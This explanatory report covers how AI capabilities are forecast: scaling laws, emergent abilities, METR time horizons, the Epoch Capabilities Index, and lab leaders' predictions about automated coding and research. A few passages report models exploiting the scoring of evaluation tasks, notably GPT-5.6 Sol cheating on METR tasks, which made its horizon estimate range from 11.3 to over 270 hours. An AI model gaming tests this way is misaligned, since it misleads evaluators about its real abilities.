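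The forecast only slightly underestimated the final model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions and the only benchmark for which Meta shows the result. This is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but ARC Challenge was an easy test of the forecast. The finished versions of Llama 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored 83.4%, 94.8% and 96.9%. Near the top, the S-shaped curve is almost flat, so a large error in the predicted likelihood barely changes the predicted accuracy. GPQA would have been a harder test, because the largest model scored only 51.1% on it.

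Meta used a similar method to choose the mix of training text. It trained several small models on each candidate mix and used the results to predict how a large model trained on that mix would perform. Choosing a mix requires less accuracy than forecasting a score, because the predictions only have to rank the best mix first.

### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

Multiple-choice accuracy depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues give an example with four options in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 40% and spreads the rest evenly, each wrong answer gets 20% and the model is right. If the other 60% all goes to one wrong answer, the model is wrong. A forecaster who correctly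 predicts the 40% therefore still can't tell whether the model will be right.

The researchers tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and measured how closely the results on each question followed training computation. On ARC Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log-probability of the correct answer. That proportion dropped to about 40% when they rescaled the probabilities of the offered options to add up to 100%. Converting the probabilities into right or wrong answers weakened the correlation further.

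Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because a shift in probability from one wrong answer to another can change the result on one question without an opposite change on other questions. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the probability of the wrong answers usually rises with computation, along with that of the correct one, presumably because larger models are better at recognising plausible answers. Forecasters might therefore be able to fit a scaling law to each wrong answer, but the data vary so widely that nobody knows how well this would work.

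Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance fell, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy to show a trend. The pattern could also change with the set-up. Results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, went up and down in one study but followed a clean scaling law in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

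The 39% figure comes from a single collection of experiments, so it is not a general success rate. Some irregularities also come from a lack of data. BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models were too similar, but a trend appeared in the study with a wider range of models. A lab still has reason to check each benchmark separately before trusting a forecast. Combining many benchmarks may also help, because combined scores tend to follow clearer trends than individual ones.

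Other researchers question whether the likelihood step is needed. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes forecasting benchmark results directly from training computation, because a badly chosen intermediate measure can introduce its own errors.

### Whether abilities emerge suddenly

Researchers have argued longest about the sudden jumps among these irregular results. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described some abilities as emergent, meaning that models perform at chance up to a certain size and far better beyond it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks as examples. If such gains come without earlier signs, a lab can't predict them from small training runs.

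In 2023 Schaeffer and co-authors argued that the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all are correct. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time, independently of the others, gets the full answer right 11% of the time. At 90% per token the score is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. As per-token accuracy improves steadily, the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which a hidden score rises steadily but the reported result jumps from 0 (fail) to 1 (pass) when that score exceeds a threshold.

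Scoring does not explain every jump, though. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested partly trained models on two large multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, and measured accuracy, the probability of the correct answer, and the Brier score (the squared error of the model's probabilities). All three began to improve only after the pretraining loss had dropped below a certain level. This is a serious objection to the scoring explanation, since the last two measures are continuous. But the Brier score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers, which Schaeffer and colleagues later identified as a source of unpredictability, so a smoother measure might still have shown earlier progress.

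Small experiments on arithmetic suggest that chance may also contribute to sudden jumps in scores. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that learned addition from different random starting points. On problems of unfamiliar length, their results formed two clusters, even on a continuous measure of error. If large models behave similarly, a lab that trains only one model of each size could see a jump that is partly luck, and it would need to repeat its small runs to find out.

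*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, adds that some tasks, including modular arithmetic, still show jumps when researchers change the metric. It also questions a statistic that researchers have used to decide whether a jump is real. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the statistic would be 8.5, too low to count as emergence, even though the gain from 20% to 90% would surprise most forecasters.

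The evidence favours using continuous measures where they exist, though they may not always give a warning. OpenAI used one such measure in its forecast for GPT-4. It had small models attempt each problem many times, which let it distinguish a pass rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. A single attempt would usually record zero in both cases. The forecaster must still convert the continuous measure into the score that people care about, because someone who needs a working program gets no benefit from a model that only comes closer to writing one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is also about what counts as mastering a task.

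### Computation after pretraining

GPT-4's exam results came mostly from pretraining. The pretrained model did as well on multiple-choice questions as the version that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Labs now invest much more in such post-training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks successfully. They also let models use more computation when answering, which raised the scores of OpenAI's models on FrontierScience.

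A formula whose only input is pretraining computation can't account for these changes. It gives the same forecast for two models pretrained with equal computation, even if one had far more reinforcement learning and generates ten times as much reasoning text before answering. To forecast such models' scores from small runs, a lab would have to vary the computation used for pretraining, reinforcement learning and answering, and measure how the three together affect scores.

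*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how high a score developers can expect to reach after post-training, given a certain amount of pretraining computation. The data cover about 7,000 model versions and six benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers fit an S-shaped curve that should lie above 98% of the scores at each level of computation. At 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, the attainable score is 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems of the mathematics benchmark MATH.

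How much post-training raises a model's score depends on what is being tested. Before post-training, models came close to the curve on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge in many fields, but were well below it on mathematics and instruction-following. For those two, a forecast based on the pretrained model alone would have been much too low.

The team then checked whether a curve fitted to models from one period, usually three months, still held for models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, more than the intended 2% of newer models scored above the curve, so forecasts from the older curve were too low. New training methods can cause this kind of error by raising scores without more pretraining computation.

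Zhang and colleagues compared old and new models only within the range of computation that both groups covered, so their results show that the curves were fairly stable for a few months, but not that they can predict the scores of a model larger than any in the data. The curves were also only modestly more accurate than a much cruder method, a single fixed score that ignored computation. On average, the share of newer models below the S-shaped curve was off by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the fixed score.

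### Models as forecasters

Some researchers train another model to make the forecast instead of choosing a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on records of publicly documented training runs. The network uses a model's losses on individual tokens and its benchmark scores so far to predict its later scores. Across 66 tasks, its predictions of accuracy were on average 44% better than those of S-shaped scaling laws.

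General-purpose language models can also forecast training runs. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 of them on 682 real runs. Each model was given the first 20% of a run, along with its settings, a description and parts of the code, and asked to predict the rest. A skill score of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means one no better than repeating the last observed value.

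On loss curves, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, meaning its error was about a third of the error from repeating the last value. The best program that only extends the curve scored nearly as well, at 0.62. The difference was larger for rewards in reinforcement learning, which are noisier. On these, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43, the best curve-fitting program in the main comparison scored 0.13, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than repeating the last value. Claude's score dropped to 0.31 on runs that individual users had uploaded, which often had sparse records.

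Background knowledge helped the models make forecasts when the early part of the loss curve was uninformative. In one experiment, the researchers made a change to the training code that took effect only after the part of the run the models could see. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Showing GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three related runs reduced its error on loss curves by 39%. Letting the models run code and search the literature added little. A lab with good records of its past runs may therefore get better forecasts than an outsider using the same model.

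The forecasters were much worse at predicting failure. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general warning method flagged 41% of the runs that later failed.

They also tested forecasts for AI agents that do research over many hours to improve a score. For a single agent's run, no forecaster beat the assumption that the score would stay at its last value. These scores tend to stay flat for long periods and then rise in steps, and the language models often predicted gains that never came. Given the early results of several runs on the same task, the models could forecast the typical final score, but no better than a simple statistical method. They were better at ranking tasks by how much the scores would still improve.

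Predicting a benchmark score without any training curve is harder still. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 to predict the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o from descriptions of 2,290 published tests, with the names of the benchmarks removed. GPT-5's average error was about 15 points, compared with 21 to 23 points for always guessing the average score. Seven doctoral students made 20 predictions each, with an average error of 19.6 points, but this sample is too small to support strong conclusions about human forecasters.

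GPT-5 predicted results published after its training data ended about as accurately as earlier ones, so it was probably not just recalling scores it had seen. An error of 15 points is still larger than many gains that labs want to forecast. GPT-5 was more useful for predicting which of two parts of a benchmark a given model would score lower on, especially when the two scores were far apart. Such comparisons could help a lab decide which test to build next, but they don't predict what its next model will score.

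## Extrapolating progress across models

Outsiders rarely have the training records that scaling laws require, and the trend in a single benchmark's scores is useful only until the benchmark saturates or proves faulty. Two measures avoid this problem by putting models from different years on one scale. METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Labs and their assessors also watch such trends for signs that AI is speeding up AI research, the subject of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

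### How METR measures a time horizon

METR wanted a scale that could cover both GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and today's agents. Testers asked GPT-2 to supply the last word of a passage and later models to write short programs. In The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, an edited interview, METR's David Rein says it is difficult to state how much harder the second task is. So METR rated every task by how long it takes a person.

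METR takes its tasks from two collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and from a set of shorter tasks. Most involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity. In one of the shortest, the model must find the file that contains a login key, which takes a person a second or two. Computing some statistics from a data file takes a person five to fifteen minutes. One of the long tasks is to train a language model without using division or exponentiation, which rules out the usual code.

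METR then pays professionals to do the tasks. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For roughly a third of the tasks, METR has no measured time and relies on estimates. The professionals start without any background on the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would be faster.

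Next, METR runs the model six times on each task, in a harness that it has chosen using a small separate set of tasks. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring, and check that it had enough tokens. METR then fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the task length at which the model's predicted success rate is 50% (the 50% time horizon), and β sets how quickly that rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting the formula equal to 80% gives the 80% time horizon, h/4^(1/β). Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes this procedure as a logistic regression on the logarithm of task length.

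The two horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.58. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about seven seconds, which mostly shows that the curve shouldn't be extrapolated that far. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would distort the result.

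A 50% horizon also doesn't mean the model has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From horizons to a doubling time

To measure the pace of progress, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. If the horizon is H₀ now and doubles every d months, then after s months it will be

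H(s) = H₀ × 2^(s/d)

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. With a larger set of tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The choice of period has a large effect on a forecast, as a model that starts with a one-hour horizon shows:

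| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years | Time to reach 160 hours (four working weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 hours | 11 hours | 4.3 years |
| 4 months | 8 hours | 64 hours | 2.4 years |
| 89 days | 17 hours | about 290 hours | 1.8 years |

A trend fitted to a short recent period is more relevant if AI development has changed, but it rests on fewer models, so an error in measuring the newest one affects it more. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. These two points alone give a doubling time of 3.4 months. But METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time would be 4.8 months at the lower end and 2.1 months at the upper end.

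The recent pace may also have a temporary cause. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of computing budgets. This is plausible because a lab can increase its spending on reinforcement learning much faster than its total budget only while that share is small.

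METR has considered other shapes for the trend. For models released up to March 2025, exponential growth at a constant rate fitted much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a particular date. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because growth showed no sign of slowing. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimate of where it levels off. This is a good reason not to forecast a particular plateau, though one remains possible.

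### The shortage of long tasks

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Long tasks are expensive to write and time. The January 2026 version of the task set raised the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. Claude Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks, which is why its interval was so wide. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

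On 3 March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme curve shapes. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The 89-day doubling time predates it.

Cheating produced a much larger uncertainty in METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026. The estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. The difference is so large because a model near the top of the test's range fails few tasks, so rescoring a handful of long ones moves the 50% point a long way. At one doubling every four months, it is equivalent to about a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider the figures robust, and forecasters can conclude little more from them than that Sol was close to or beyond the limit of the test.

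METR's latest attempt to extend the scale came out on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on public models' ability to do AI research, and its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, the update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse when a task required judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

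METR is also trying a measure that does not require tasks with a pass mark. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets and the human on larger ones. Because the measure is in money, it has no fixed upper limit. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed in this contest, and the models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain, and one contest can't support a general trend.

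### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Epoch AI avoids the cost of writing long tasks by reusing existing benchmarks. The difficulty is that no benchmark suits every model. GPT-4 would score close to zero on many tests from 2026, and testers have little reason to run a new model on a test from 2021. Epoch therefore uses item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare students who took different papers:

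P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of a correct answer. The last symbol, a, is the question's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for an index of individual mathematics questions. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, with the score in place of the probability.

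Two models that have taken different benchmarks can be compared if a third model has taken both. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a new model scores 50% on a hard one, and neither has taken the other's benchmark. A third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. For simplicity, let a be 1 for both benchmarks. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), is the inverse of σ, so it gives θ − b. For the third model, this is about 2 on the easy benchmark and −2 on the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 4 units more difficult. A model that scores 50% has an ability equal to the benchmark's difficulty, so the new model is 4 units more able than the old one. The formula then predicts that the new model would score 98% on the easy benchmark and the old model 2% on the hard one.

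With real data, Epoch estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from many overlapping scores. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The connection is only as reliable as the overlapping scores. If the third model had seen leaked answers to the easy benchmark and would have scored 73% without them, its logit there should be 1 instead of 2, and the gap between the old and new models should be 3 units instead of 4. Faulty tasks also distort the results, because the formula assumes that a sufficiently able model will score 100%. For another index, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, Epoch first rescales each score so that guessing counts as 0 and the estimated ceiling counts as 1. The formula also gives each model a single ability value, although a model may be much better at mathematics than at office work.

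### Whether progress has sped up

In April 2026 Epoch tested whether progress had accelerated, using the ECI, METR's horizons, the mathematics index and the WeirdML index. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the models released up to a certain date, measured how well each curve predicted later models, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. The main comparison covered predictions up to six months ahead. This resembles real forecasting, and curves that fit the past well but extrapolate badly score poorly.

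Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch used the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so a straight line on that measure means exponential growth. Epoch found that a single exponential no longer described the horizons best. Several curves that bend upwards predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

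The WeirdML index showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each of its tasks and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that labs have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and labs can train models on the results. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

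Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, reports that the best ECI score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In September 2026, Epoch estimated a similar rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. So growth has been faster since 2024, but has not obviously kept accelerating. The first estimate has also been accurate as a forecast so far. Adding 15 points a year to GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 gives about 166 for September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167. But this test covers only thirteen months, and Epoch's scores change slightly whenever it re-estimates the index.

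The two measures are consistent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. The agreement is partly circular, since the rule comes from past models that have both scores, but forecasters can use the rule to estimate horizons for models beyond METR's range. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used this approach with Anthropic's internal capability index and estimated that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

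### Objections to the human time scale

The time horizon depends on how long people took to do the tasks, and Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's human testers were few and unrepresentative. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how errors in the human times affect the horizons. METR ignores failed human attempts, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

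The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the line on the logarithmic chart moves up without getting steeper. A factor of 2.3 would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months, assuming one doubling every four months. An error that varies with task length could still distort the trend. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and real progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

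Another objection is that a longer task is not always harder for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models using a flexible curve to relate difficulty to the logarithm of human time, where METR had used a fixed relationship. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, but rose steadily across shorter and longer ones. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

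Lee gives GPT-4, from March 2023, a horizon of 4 minutes, and o1 was at 40 minutes by the end of 2024. Models crossed the easy stretch at about the time progress appears to accelerate, which may partly explain the fast growth in the fit since 2024. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the ECI also accelerated and does not use human times.

### Whether the trends apply to real work

METR's tasks come mainly from software, but other fields show a similar trend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the analysis to nine benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, computer use and self-driving. Horizons grew at broadly similar rates across these benchmarks, but their lengths differed greatly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. A forecaster might therefore apply the doubling time to a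 new field with some confidence, but would have to measure that field's current horizon separately.

The cleanness of the tasks is a more serious problem than their subject matter. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: software can score them automatically, they involve no other people or agents, they rarely require conserving a limited resource, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. METR accepts the point and has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. The ECI has the same weakness, because most of its benchmarks also have answers that are easy to check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work from Epoch's offices, and none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the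 standard Epoch expects of employees.

Rein concedes that the material labs train on is closer to METR's tasks than to a random selection of valuable work, so the horizon may not predict performance on real work well. His colleague Beth Barnes argues that METR's tasks should produce a steadier trend than many other benchmarks because METR chose them without regard to what models could do at the time. Many benchmark makers, she says, pick problems that current models fail, and scores on such problems tend to rise sharply soon afterwards.

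OpenAI's records of its own research allow a rough comparison with real work. *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, estimates that agents' success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam calculates from OpenAI's data that the 80% horizon on this work is only about 16 minutes, even after allowing for unclear or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes on similar data from Google. He estimates that horizons derived from the ECI are more than 30 times longer, and concludes that real progress is much slower than the charts suggest.

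That conclusion depends on the 80% bar. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months, which is close to the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because success improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve. These estimates are uncertain because each curve is fitted to only two points and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks behind them. Still, METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to the 50% one, and these records suggest that in real work they may not. Anyone forecasting when agents can work without supervision should therefore forecast the 80% horizon separately, using data on short tasks.

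## What the labs predicted about their own systems

A lab can test its unreleased models and knows what it plans to train next, so its leaders should be able to predict its progress better than an outsider who sees only public scores. Outsiders can check few of the leaders' predictions, because most lack a deadline or a clear test. Of the two most specific predictions that have come due, one about code was too early, and one about an automated research assistant came true by the definition of the company that made it.

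### Amodei on code and what comes after it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025 that we were not far from a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", and said that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ..." (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). The first prediction was for June to September 2025, and the second was for March 2026.

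Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. Nobody has a reliable count for all the world's code, so the practical way to test his prediction is to look at Anthropic's own code. That is probably a lenient test, since few companies use AI as heavily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

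Anthropic's leaders have also claimed 90% or more, but that figure counts scripts and experimental code that never reach the company's products. Anthropic calls the 80% figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include code that ordinary software generated. If such software produced 10% of all merged lines and Claude wrote 80%, Claude would have written 89% (80/90) of the lines written by either Claude or a person.

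Amodei's 90% prediction was too early. Even on a generous reading, Claude's share of Anthropic's production code had only just reached 90% by May 2026, eight months after the deadline. Anthropic gives no figure for September 2025, but the share was probably lower then, because its engineers' output rose most steeply in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. The prediction of "essentially all" had not come true there by May 2026 either, although the word "may" makes it nearly impossible to refute. Amodei was still much closer than anyone who had expected AI's share to stay below a third.

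At the same event Amodei said that in two, three or perhaps four years, between March 2027 and March 2029, models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do anything a remote worker does on a computer, including tasks that take months. He put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent". Lab leaders rarely give a probability, and this one would let others score the forecast properly if the outcome were clear. Testers could check the claim about computer work with long tasks like METR's, but Amodei named no test for the intelligence of a Nobel Prize winner.

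In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there", though he might not have predicted the specific direction of code. A margin of a year or two is reasonable for a five-year forecast, but it would also mean counting the failed prediction about code as correct.

Anthropic's June article also forecasts that, if the trend in METR's time horizons continues, models could do tasks that take a skilled person days in 2026, and tasks that take weeks in 2027. The first forecast was very likely to come true, because METR had already put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is two working days. The second follows from the trend. If the horizon was 16 hours in April 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches 40 hours, or one working week, after about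 five months and 80 hours after about nine. Checking the second forecast will require long tasks, which METR has struggled to produce.

### OpenAI's research intern

In late October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had "set internal goals" of having an automated AI research intern running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips used to train and run models) by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal" (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*).

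A company can set an ambitious goal to focus its staff even if it expects to miss it, so a missed goal is not necessarily evidence of a poor forecast. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, Altman described the dates as plausible during a livestream. The Information, a technology news site, nevertheless treated them as a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

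Neither man gave a probability in these accounts, so no one can calculate the forecast's Brier score (its squared error). "Plausible" could mean a 90% chance or a 50% chance, which would score 0.01 and 0.25 respectively if the intern arrived on time.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman's post had not defined the term. OpenAI did not report whether the system ran on hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

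The announcement includes plenty of evidence that OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. By mid-August, the median researcher's daily agent use would have cost a customer more than $600, and the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Agent time counts towards the total whether or not the agent succeeds at its task.

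OpenAI's data on how often agents succeed are closer to what the definition describes. Success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to step in at least once. Those tasks would take a person at most one working day, while the definition mentions tasks of a few days. According to OpenAI's later figures, agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so they would presumably fail on most tasks of a few days.

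Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes. This is strong evidence against leaving them unsupervised, but it does not refute OpenAI's claim, because OpenAI's definition allows for human direction and sets no success rate. A human intern also needs correction on a day-long task. In July, Noam Brown of OpenAI told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. His comparison would be a better test than OpenAI's definition if someone ran it with real interns and blind graders.

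OpenAI therefore met its goal on time, but the definition allowed frequent failure, and only OpenAI judged whether the goal had been met. The result is weak evidence of OpenAI's skill at forecasting, since the company could also direct staff and computing power towards the goal.

The March 2028 target is more demanding. ARY News' *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman* reports that Pachocki described a system that could deliver large research projects autonomously. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote of an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision" and claimed strong progress towards it. If people still choose the projects and correct the system every few days in March 2028, it might meet the September 2026 description but not Pachocki's. According to OpenAI's records, high-level planning was still a minimal share of what its agents produced in August.

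### Measuring how much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduced an R&D Automation Index that rates the company's research and development tasks by how much AI is involved. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the ratings follow a scale by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and Anthropic says that Claude "leads" the work.

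Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area. Part of the increase may come from the way the scale is divided into levels. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all up to it. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic also acknowledges that labs have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky.

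The index also can't be read as a speed. Anthropic itself cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing according to which the slowest parts of a process limit the whole. If a fraction f of the work becomes k times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose for simplicity that the index measures shares of working time. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time, the work as a whole would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. If AI doubled the speed of the 90% at AL3 or above, the work would go 1/(0.1 + 0.45), or about 1.8, times as fast. Assistance across most of the work can therefore speed it up more than near-autonomy in a quarter of it. This is consistent with METR's investigation of Anthropic, in which staff said that research advances mainly with AI's help and not through fully autonomous contributions.

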